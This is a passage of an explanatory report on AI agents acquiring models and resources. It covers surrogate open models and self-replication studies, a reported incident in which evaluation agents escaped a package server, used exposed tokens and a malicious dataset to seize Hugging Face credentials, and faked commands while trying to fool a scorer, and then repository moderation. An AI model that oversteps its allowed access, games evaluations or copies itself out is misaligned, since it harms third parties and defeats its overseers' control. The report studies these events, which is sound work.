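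Another objection in Live Science is that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention. This is persuasive for an ordinary office, but less so for organisations with the large GPUs an agent would need. The Qwen3.5 weights were about 119 GB, which takes roughly 16 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit per second, and these organisations routinely move files of that size. Air and colleagues also found that agents used several transfer methods, so defenders would have no single pattern to look for.

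The criticisms are mostly about the break-in. They cast little doubt on the finding that an agent can install an open model on a machine it already controls, and an agent whose user has given it a rented GPU doesn't need to break in.

Air and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe Qwen3.6-27B as running on consumer hardware. They tested it on a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, and the compressed version that fits on a gaming card might succeed less often.

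### What a surrogate inherits

A surrogate is a copy of the agent only in a limited sense. The agent can easily pass on its current task, rules and notes, which the scaffold supplies as text. If it runs on a closed model, it can't easily transfer its weights, which are the source of most of its abilities and much of its character, such as how honest or cautious it is.

| What the agent sets up elsewhere | Abilities | Trained dispositions | Instructions and notes | Needs the original provider |
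|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own weights and scaffold | Same | Same | Same | No |
| A surrogate with its scaffold | The surrogate's | The surrogate's | Same | No |
| Its scaffold alone | Same | Same | Same | Yes |

The loss of ability could be large in Palisade's case. Opus 4.6 installed a working surrogate 81% of the time, but an agent running on the same Qwen model copied itself only 19% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the Qwen agents had to hand over part of the job to a second agent, and many failed at that point. In later tests against different targets, Qwen copies trying to spread further succeeded 9% and then 6% of the time.

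These rates help determine whether a surrogate could keep spreading. If each copy makes *n* attempts and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a copy produces *np* new copies on average. The number of copies tends to grow only if *np* is greater than 1. For the number to grow, each copy would need to make at least six attempts at a 19% success rate, or at least twelve at 9%, assuming there were enough suitable targets.

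Whether a surrogate would share the original agent's aims depends on where those aims came from. If an agent is instructed to keep a website running, the surrogate can read the same instructions and carry on. But the instructions probably don't cover whether to lie to a supplier, or whether to stop when a stranger objects, so the surrogate would rely on its own training in those cases. A surrogate whose refusal behavior has been removed might act quite differently from the agent that installed it.

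This weakens one argument for expecting surrogates. Bostrom thought that agents would try to keep their final goals intact, but an agent that wanted to preserve values learned in training would gain little by handing its work to a model with different values. It would have more reason to copy out its own weights. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment consistent with this. After researchers fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, it tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

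An agent that cared only about finishing a task would have more use for a surrogate. But it would have to trust a model whose behaviour it couldn't fully predict, as people do when they use agents. The Palisade results don't show how well this would work, because Palisade counted a surrogate as a success as soon as it answered requests, whether or not it could continue the job.

### Training a successor instead

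An agent could also try to pass on its abilities by training a new model. Hintze tested this in November 2026 in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, using a stricter definition of replication than Palisade's. A model had to write out a program, which Hintze calls a genome, that would build and train a new model, and the new model had to write out the program in turn. The genome passed the test only if the offspring also produced working offspring. Copying a weight file did not count, because perfect copies can't evolve.

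Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which is 1,791 bytes long and trains a model with about 1.2 million parameters that learns only its own genome. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal.

Hintze then asked other models to write a genome, giving them up to five rounds with feedback on their failures. Five of nine flagship models succeeded. So did Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, two of the seven open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Hintze also ran eighteen compressed models locally, most of them smaller, and none succeeded. One flagship model, Opus 5.5, failed only because Anthropic's filter blocked the direct request. Working as a coding agent, it had written every genome in the study's other experiments.

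The successful models designed tiny replicators that had almost no knowledge, rather than reproducing themselves. This is a programming feat, but it does not give a leading model a way to spread.

To find out whether a real language model could pass on what it knows, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest available, and fine-tuned it to write out a genome. The genome made the parent generate a large amount of text, then trained a new network, starting from random weights, to match the parent's predictions. Hintze measured how much ability survived as

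recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance).

After training on 2 billion tokens, the child copied the genome so well that most of its own offspring worked. But its recovery on standard benchmarks was only about one third. A curve that levels off at about 0.41 and a straight line fit the data equally well, so it isn't yet clear whether more training would close the gap. Producing even this weak child took two days on a data-centre GPU or three on a gaming card.

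Instructions therefore passed to the next generation far more easily than abilities. Information can also decay over many generations if nothing depends on it. In another of Hintze's experiments, a line of small models carried 100 facts that had no effect on which models survived. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors and the model could answer only 84 of the questions. An aim that didn't help a line of models survive might fade in the same way, though the experiment tested only facts.

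This would be even harder for an agent running on a closed model, because Hintze's method uses the parent's full set of probabilities for each next token, and the agent would usually have only the text it generates. An existing open model would be a much more capable successor than anything the agent could train this way.

### Copying only the scaffold

An agent takes the fewest resources to continue elsewhere if it copies its scaffold, instructions, notes and access key without the model's weights. The copy calls the same closed model over the internet. It needs no GPU, and its files may total a few megabytes instead of 119 gigabytes, so the objection that replication would be conspicuous hardly applies.

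The new copy has the same abilities and refusals because it uses the same model. It can keep working after someone switches off the first machine, and several copies can work in parallel. Developers start second instances of agents every day, so copying an agent is alarming only if nobody approved it.

An agent that copies its scaffold still depends on the model's provider. Every copy needs a working account, and if they all share one key, the provider can stop them all by cancelling it. An agent could try to open more accounts, but the models in RepliBench never passed an identity check.

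The scaffold could also switch to an open model that another company hosts, and the agent still wouldn't have to move any weights. The agent would then have the surrogate model's abilities and dispositions, and would depend on a provider that is easier to replace.

### Escaping the provider's supervision

A provider can cut off a closed model for reasons unrelated to what a particular agent is doing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Days later, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, the company disabled access after a US order restricting the model for foreign nationals. Any agent that depended on Fable 5 would have stopped working. An agent with an open model already installed could have continued, though less capably, so businesses have good reason to keep one in reserve.

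The developer of an open model also can't monitor requests to copies that people run locally, as Michigan Public notes. By contrast, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes misuse of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus between December 2025 and August 2026 that the company found and disrupted. It could do so because the requests passed through its own systems.

Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. 10a Labs searched GitHub for applications built around refusal-removed models and found 1,643, of which it classed 411 as explicitly malicious. The rest could have had either legitimate or harmful uses. A search like this doesn't show what anyone has done with the published applications.

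An agent on a closed model would only partly escape its provider's view by using an open model. As long as the closed model directs the work, its provider can see it search for an open model, download the files and write instructions for the surrogate. The provider can't see what the surrogate does next, but it can see any results that return to the agent. To escape entirely, the agent would have to leave all further decisions to the surrogate and do without its own model's abilities.

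People other than the provider can also monitor or stop the agent's use of a model. The owner of the computer running a local model can record every request to the server, block its network connection or turn the machine off. If the agent rents a machine, the cloud company can suspend the account when a payment fails or someone complains. An open model on a company's own hardware may even be easier for the company to inspect than a closed one, since all the traffic stays on its own network, but only if somebody there knows that the agent installed it.

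## What agents have taken without permission

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents taking resources without permission. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could attack software. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside account based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

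### Missing files in May

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, many of which have no direct internet access. Agents still need code packages, so the company ran its own Artifactory package server, which fetched packages from public registries for them. Many agents shared one login to the server.

On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. It couldn't reach them, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. After a long search for a way round the block, the agent tried to make the package server fetch outside material, and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note on the package server asking any agent that found the file to upload it.

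The next day, another agent in the same experiment needed the same file. Unlike the spreadsheet agent, it had permission to use the internet through a controlled channel. When public searches didn't find the file, it tried Hugging Face, using a token that someone had left exposed online.

On 26 May, agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens, used them to create a repository, and built a proxy (a relay that forwards web requests) on a Space, one of the site's hosted applications. They first used the proxy to search Google for the identifier of a file they had been trying to download. They then requested access to two gated benchmark datasets. The proxy was working about an hour after the first download request. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode is connected to the July intrusion, though the agents behaved in much the same way.

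### From the package server to Hugging Face

The July agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task identifies a flaw in a program, which the agent must exploit to get a "flag", a secret string that proves the attack worked. Agents were told that getting the flag any other way would count as a failure. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks.

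OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. But an agent that could install packages could also create folders on the package server, and other agents could read the folders' names. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used a folder name to ask for help. More than 50 agents joined in within hours. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the server as a message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

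Even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000, only about 6% of the agents used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. However, Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined.

The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server OpenAI had given them to acquire packages. On 9 July, they took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left accessible without a login, and used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. OpenAI counted 14 tokens, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones.

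Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their credentials. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. They had administrator-level access across several of the company's computing clusters less than 13 hours after they first ran commands on one of its servers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

The agents succeeded more through persistence than efficiency, and they wasted more time than a human attacker could. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, examines files that the agents left in two public repositories. It describes agents rebuilding tools they already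 had and guessing file names one by one when a single directory listing would have given them all.

OpenAI was slow to recognise what was happening. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July. Schneier on Security asks why US authorities haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory.

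### What the agents took

The table sorts what the agents obtained between May and July. CyberGym is a benchmark similar to ExploitGym, with many of the same tasks.

| Resource | What the agents took or used | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark material | A 16 MB archive and a 731 MB file from CyberGym, and rows from private datasets | Private data on Hugging Face |
| Credentials | Exposed user tokens, then Hugging Face's own production credentials | Public web pages and datasets, then Hugging Face's servers |
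| Code | Exploit code for a known Linux flaw, and four private code repositories | The public internet, and Hugging Face |
| Storage | Public Hugging Face repositories, and an account at another hosting service | Other people's accounts, opened with exposed credentials |
| Computing and network access | Two proxy Spaces, the application on Modal, and 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers | Other people's accounts, and Hugging Face |

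Only the Linux exploit was openly available to download. The agents used it on 19 July to gain more control over OpenAI's own machines, and that use was the violation. Anyone could copy the exposed tokens, but each one gave access to somebody else's account. An agent will miss this distinction if it treats everything it can find online as available to use.

The agents also exposed the stolen data by posting it in the two public repositories. HiddenLayer catalogued 544 files there and retrieved 510 of them without logging in. The files included a cloud credential that was still valid when the agents posted it and details of how Hugging Face's internal systems were connected. A criminal who found the repositories that evening could have used both.

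The harm to customers appears to have been narrower. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the agents read the contents of only five customer datasets, all of which had names or files that suggested a link to the benchmarks.

### No sign of another AI model

The agents had write access to a site that hosts about three million models, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe an agent downloading or running another AI model during the incident.

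On 9 July, an agent asked the board for credentials to a gated dataset so that it could read the records inside. The records covered attempts at CyberGym by GLM-5, an open model.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an OpenAI research model that the company never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that other models produced a small fraction of the activity. Hugging Face's first disclosure had raised the possibility that the agents were running on an unrestricted open-weight model, but as far as anyone has found, they weren't.

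These agents had little to gain from an open model. They could already hack well enough to find unknown flaws, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that would have blocked them. An open model would be more useful to an agent that lacked an ability or was blocked by a filter. The incident is therefore strong evidence about whether agents would take credentials, data and computing power, but weak evidence about whether they would take models.

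### Tasks that no model could solve

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The chance that an unsolved task came up, divided by the same chance for a solved one, was

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

An agent with a task that some model had solved could usually make progress on it, and seldom needed the board.

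A model's success or failure on a task doesn't establish whether the task has a legitimate solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, 71 more than the number no model has solved. If the estimate is right, models have given correct answers to dozens of tasks that had no legitimate solution, presumably by getting the flag some other way. But the estimate could be too high.

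Several other conditions made the behaviour more likely. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters and detailed instructions it uses in its products. It allowed some agents far more reasoning than customers get, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to end up on the board. It had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

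Training had rewarded similar behaviour before. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied the code, and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no setting for it. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the timestamp directly. OpenAI's review found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The agents may have been repeating behaviour that training had rewarded, rather than working out afresh that outside resources would be useful.

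Agents also broke rules when their tasks were blocked in smaller tests, including the office jobs set by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues and PostTrainBench, where Kimi K2.5 swapped models. These tests used models from several companies, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, and they link to an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute. But OpenAI describes its own case as the first known unauthorised attack by a group of agents.

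### Looking for solutions, or for the scorer

Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the intrusion as an attempt to cheat. Hugging Face says the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI writes that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend.

Wijk and colleagues found a more complicated motive. Many of the agents already had their answers, because agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task within hours of the first message. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a model would check their transcripts. They expected it to fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they didn't submit the flags. Instead, they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and hoped to find clues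 in records of earlier runs on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, so the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary even as a way to cheat.

To study motives in more detail, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Most of the 100 gave more than one reason for joining.

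| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for around 60% of them, and solutions or records were for roughly 30%, so the disagreement with OpenAI and Hugging Face is mostly about emphasis. Records of earlier runs could serve both purposes, and Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. They also didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

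The investigation had other limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't question the research model. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but they state that no redaction was important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

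The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. At least 96 contained commands or results that the agents had faked while practising ways to fool the scorer. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious, but better ones would have been harder to spot.

Their inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI did examine this, but it was investigating its own models.

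### Knowing the rules

These agents seldom declined a useful resource, though Thorstad argued that an agent might do so because it cares about other things too. Many recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it".

A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another had a credential that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but left them alone on ethical grounds while continuing to investigate. When an agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first appears to have obeyed. It is odd that agents would refuse to email a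 request for access during a break-in, and it suggests that their training had covered some kinds of misconduct much better than others.

Wijk and colleagues also searched the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, and none of them went on to do it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to report anything. OpenAI could address the second problem by giving agents a channel for reporting misconduct, though nobody knows how often they would use it.

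### Resources for the task, or resources in general

The incident can be read as nothing more than an extreme effort to finish a task. The great majority of the agents that used the board had tasks that no model had solved. One of the leading coordinators asked others to look inside Hugging Face for any connection to the programs they were attacking, and it seemed to lose interest when they found none. The agents also avoided needless damage in at least one respect. According to an account of the attack quoted in Fortune, every destructive command they sent to cloud services was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

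Some agents gave up their own chances of success, which is hard to reconcile with the drive for self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom expected. Agents on the board asked for volunteers to run experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task. One agent approved an experiment only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead. Another volunteer was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, but decided to do so after other agents pressured it.

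The agents also appear to have gathered more than their tasks required. Two thirds of the 100 recruits expressed an interest in infrastructure or credentials in general. HiddenLayer found tools for listing everything in a cloud account, reading backup copies of disks, and trying to get into a database. It concluded that the toolkit was "much wider than the goal", although it says its files can't establish motive. The agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code and messaging system. Staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on OpenAI's own package server.

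Some of these resources outlasted the agents that gathered them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Later agents can use what earlier ones leave in a shared place, so a group can accumulate resources without any agent planning beyond its current task.

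The second reading is closer to Bostrom's thesis, which is about acquiring resources as a means to other goals. An agent that collects credentials because they might be useful is behaving as the thesis predicts, even if it only wants to pass a test. By contrast, an agent that wanted resources for their own sake would keep gathering them even when they wouldn't help with any task, and neither investigation reports this.

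The evidence of stockpiling is also weaker than it first appears. An agent that doesn't know where to find information about a scorer has good reason to look everywhere. Hundreds of agents searching at once, with limited memory and much duplicated work, would accumulate many tools and credentials even if none of them intended to stockpile.

Neither reading fully explains why agents helped one another to their own disadvantage. OpenAI says they did so because it had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and the habit carried over to unofficial channels. A researcher at OpenAI suggested something similar to Wijk and colleagues, who did not investigate it. If OpenAI's explanation is right, some agents took resources to benefit a group that nobody had asked them to join.

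A direct test would give agents tasks they could solve, leave the same credentials and servers accessible, and record what they took after they had their answers. Agents that cared only about the task should take nothing more. The 93% figure is a partial substitute, since it shows that agents with solvable tasks rarely appeared on the board. But it counts the tasks agents discussed, not the resources they gathered.

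### What OpenAI's normal setup changes

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI says the rate "can" drop more than a hundredfold with the system prompt (standing instructions) and scaffold from its products, so this may be the best result rather than the typical one. The company calls the experiments preliminary and does not give the underlying rates. Its report attributes the result to ChatGPT's scaffold in one place and to Codex's in another.

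Even so, a large drop would be evidence against the model having a fixed tendency to seek resources, because it would show that changing the instructions and software is enough to suppress most of the behaviour. It would also mean that the July figures greatly overstate how often customers' agents would do this.

Even a hundredfold drop might not prevent another attack. It would have left seven of the 700 agents in July. The attack depended on a handful of discoveries, and a single agent made two of them, finding the tokens and then the way to extract Hugging Face's credentials. The other agents mostly copied and extended what a few had found. But with only seven agents, the message board would have been much emptier, and they might never have found one another.

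OpenAI's products also have an optional check in which a second model reviews risky commands before they run. In preliminary tests, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript from the incident. Since July, the company has expanded its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

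## How repositories moderate and restrict what agents can obtain

OpenAI's new instructions and monitoring act on the agent, while a repository can decide whether to host a file and who may download it. But most of a repository's checks apply to accounts, and an agent often uses a person's account.

### What a token proves

On Hugging Face, an agent needs a token to read private or gated files, or to upload anything. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three kinds of token. A read token gives access to every repository its owner can read, including private ones that belong to the owner's organisation. A write token also allows changes. A fine-grained token can be limited to a single model.

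Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each application. In its example, an employee gets access to a gated model, then creates a fine-grained token so that the company's software can read that model and nothing else private. A user could create a similar token for an agent. But the hub checks only whether a token is valid and what it permits, so it can't distinguish an agent using its user's token from the user.

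In June, Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced service accounts, which give software its own identity. These accounts belong to a company instead of an employee and work only through fine-grained tokens. Hugging Face can tell from a service account that the user is a program, but not whether it is an agent or other software, such as a nightly backup script. Service accounts are optional and available only to enterprise customers.

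When Cursor or Claude Code fetches a Hugging Face page about a research paper, the site sends a plain-text version that uses fewer tokens, according to Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026). This helps agents read the pages and doesn't restrict what they can obtain. Recognising agents by name would also be an unreliable way to restrict them, because a program can usually change or leave out the name it sends with a request.

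### Rate limits

As of September 2025, Hugging Face limited how many requests a user could make in five minutes, according to its *Hub documentation*.

| Plan | API requests | File requests | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account (per IP address) | 500 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Free account | 1,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| PRO account | 2,500 | 12,000 | 400 |
| Enterprise Plus organisation | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

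The hub's rate limits hardly affect an agent that wants one model. Even the 1.5-terabyte DeepSeek model takes about 300 file requests if its weights come in 5 GB files, which is a tenth of the five-minute allowance for an agent without an account. The download would take more than three hours at 1 gigabit per second, so connection speed limits the agent much more than the hub does.

Reading every model's web page would be harder for an agent. At 100 pages every five minutes, reading all 3.2 million would take more than three months. Rate limits therefore protect the site from heavy traffic, whoever causes it, but do little to control what anyone obtains.

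### Terms and approval

Gating is the first control that requires the user to do anything. By default, approval is automatic once the user agrees to share a username and email address with the model's authors and accepts any terms they have set. Authors can instead choose to review each request manually. They can also withdraw access later, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, but this doesn't delete a copy the user has already downloaded.

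Users have to request access in a browser, according to a 2024 version of Hugging Face's instructions. This stops an agent that has only a command line and a token that lacks access, but not one that can operate a browser in which its user is logged in. In May, OpenAI's agents managed to request access to two gated datasets using other people's tokens. The datasets' authors would probably have seen the names of the tokens' owners, who didn't know about the requests.

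When access to a model requires manual approval, the model's publisher decides who gets it. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user had received permission on Meta's own site but couldn't get it on Hugging Face. Someone replied that Meta's employees decide these requests, that Hugging Face doesn't normally intervene, and that the user could look for another available model. An agent that was refused access could do the same.

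An author who reads each request might notice an odd name or an implausible purpose, but this won't reveal an agent that uses a real researcher's account. Authors can also have a program approve requests through the hub's API, so a request may be both made and approved without a person involved.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), an early academic study, treats gating as a form of friction and notes that hosts don't verify the contact details people give. Nobody seems to have measured how many people, or agents, give up when they encounter a gated model. Such a study would have to count those who got the same model elsewhere, which the hub's own records don't show.

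### Scanning and labels

Malware scanning examines the file, so it works the same way whether a person or an agent requests it. According to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the company Protect AI scans models on the platform for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download. An agent that requests a model by name from the command line may never open the results page. The scan also misses hidden triggers in the weights.

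Labels are an even weaker control because uploaders choose them. The label "abliterated" may deter a cautious user, but it is the easiest search term for anyone who wants such a model. If the hub banned the word, the models would be harder to find but also harder to count.

### What the rules ban

The final control is removal, and Hugging Face, the code host GitHub, the image-model site Civitai and the skills registry ClawHub each have different criteria for what they remove.

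| Site | Examples of what it bans | How it enforces its rules | Automated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Malicious code, tools for unauthorised access, sexual content without consent | Staff remove content and suspend accounts | Bans "unauthorized bot APIs" but offers service accounts |
| GitHub | AI tools for making violent extremist content or non-consensual sexual images | Staff judge each project in context | Allows machine accounts that a person registers |
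| Civitai | Models of real people, since May 2025 | The company removes them after a notice period | Issues keys for automated downloads |
| ClawHub | Malicious skills | Scans uploads, and hides skills that several users report | Relies on publishers' GitHub accounts |

Hugging Face bans unauthorised bots, according to a rule quoted in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The rule doesn't define an unauthorised bot, and it is unlikely to cover every agent, since Hugging Face builds tools for agents. The same list bans proxies that bypass restrictions, which OpenAI's agents appear to have violated when they built proxies on the site in May and July.

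GitHub's terms have long required a human to open each account, and they let that person set up a machine account if they accept responsibility for what it does. ClawHub's requirements were much looser in early 2026, when anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

These rules mostly govern what people upload. None of them covers an agent that downloads a permitted file for a forbidden purpose, and repository operators rarely learn how a file is used after it is downloaded.

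### Where Hugging Face draws the line

Hugging Face's policy prohibits content "designed to" disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access to them. Whether this covers a model with its refusals removed depends on how one reads "designed", because removing refusals also makes the model answer harmless questions it used to decline.

Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber". In November, its uploader still offered another version, described simply as abliterated, to users who accepted its terms, and said it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people's models also remained online even though their names or descriptions advertised offensive hacking. One uploader reported testing a model by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't respond when asked why it had removed that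 model and not the others.

If moderators flagged a file because of its name, the uploader can comply by renaming it. GitHub's approach is a little harder to evade because its staff look at a project's configuration, documentation, links to other sites, and the kind of support its maintainers give. But reviewing each project takes time, and 10a Labs found more than 12,000 repositories on Hugging Face alone that were connected with removing safeguards.

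A hub could test how a model behaves instead of reading its description, by running the model on a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. The closest thing to a trial of this is *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit of Hugging Face's Spaces by the European non-profit AI Forensics. AI Forensics asked nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. In August, the group then published a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of producing such images.

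Hugging Face reportedly said that it wasn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform, according to a letter from Senator Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The prototype suggests that the company could still find more violations without waiting for reports. It doesn't refute the company's claim, because testing an application once is much easier than checking everything people do with it. Testing every language model would take far more computing resources, since someone has to load each one into memory, but the company could start with those that have many downloads or a suspicious label.

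Earlier research also found that repositories often failed to enforce their rules. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, mostly on Civitai. According to the summary by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, 96% of the models targeted women, and many were evidently meant to produce sexual images, although the sites' terms forbade this.

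### Exposed tokens, and what changed after July

Hugging Face has done more about exposed tokens than about models modified to remove refusals. After someone gained unauthorised access to secrets stored in Spaces in 2024, the company revoked the tokens among those secrets and made fine-grained tokens the default, SecurityWeek reported. Administrators of paying organisations can also monitor and revoke their members' tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*.

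Anyone who finds another person's Hugging Face token can now cancel it with a single request. The token stops working immediately, and Hugging Face emails the owner. An agent that finds an exposed token could therefore protect the owner as easily as it could use the token. For automated software builds, Hugging Face can issue a token that expires soon after the job starts, so an agent is less likely to find one that still works later.

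After the July intrusion, Hugging Face fixed the two flaws that had let a malicious dataset run code on its servers. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, and changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It also advised users to replace their tokens.

Some later changes make accounts safer in general. On 14 July, one day after shutting the intruders out, Hugging Face introduced ready-made sets of token permissions, such as read-only access (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). Given the timing, it had probably planned the change already. By November, users could also sign in with a fingerprint or security key, according to a later edition of the company's *Changelog*. That makes it harder for an agent to log in with a stolen password, but a stolen token still works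 without a login.

All of this protects the company and its users from theft but doesn't restrict what an agent may openly download. The content policy doesn't seem to have changed either. The version that ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* captured in late August was still dated 10 April 2025.

Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), who runs Nvidia, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and that users wouldn't need Nvidia's chips. He didn't announce any change to moderation.

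### Copies elsewhere

Removal works best on a file that exists in only one place, which is seldom true of a popular model. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people and gave uploaders a short notice period before removing the models. Users organised on Discord to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. 404 Media reported the result in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The notice period was fair to uploaders, but it also gave users time to copy the models.

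A hub can catch an exact re-upload by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. But changing even one byte changes the fingerprint, so a compressed model or a blend of two models won't match the original, even though it may behave much like it. Hugging Face can list a model's compressed copies and adapters, which would help a moderator find them, but an uploader who wants to avoid attention can leave out the connection to the original.

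Some simple arithmetic shows why a moderator has to find nearly all the copies. If a model has *n* copies and a moderator finds each one with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one survives = 1 − *qⁿ*.

If each copy of a model has a 90% chance (*q*) of being removed, a model with two copies has a 19% chance of surviving, and one with twenty has an 88% chance. In practice the removals aren't independent, because a moderator who finds one copy will probably look for others. But the formula covers only one hub, and the model can be copied again from any copy that survives.

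Repositories cannot control files on private machines. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs said that leading labs can put filters in front of dangerous capabilities, but "the copies already downloaded never will" have them.

### What a gate still achieves

Gating is more useful against agents than these limits suggest, because agents often work to a deadline. An agent with ten hours to finish a job can't wait two days for manual approval. It may choose an ungated model instead, which is a good outcome if the author was worried about that particular model, but a poor one if the substitute is an altered copy from a stranger.

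A gate also gives the author a list of accounts with access, so the author can contact their owners if the model turns out to have a fault or is used in an attack. The list may lead to the wrong person, as it would have in May, but it still identifies a compromised account and a token to cancel.

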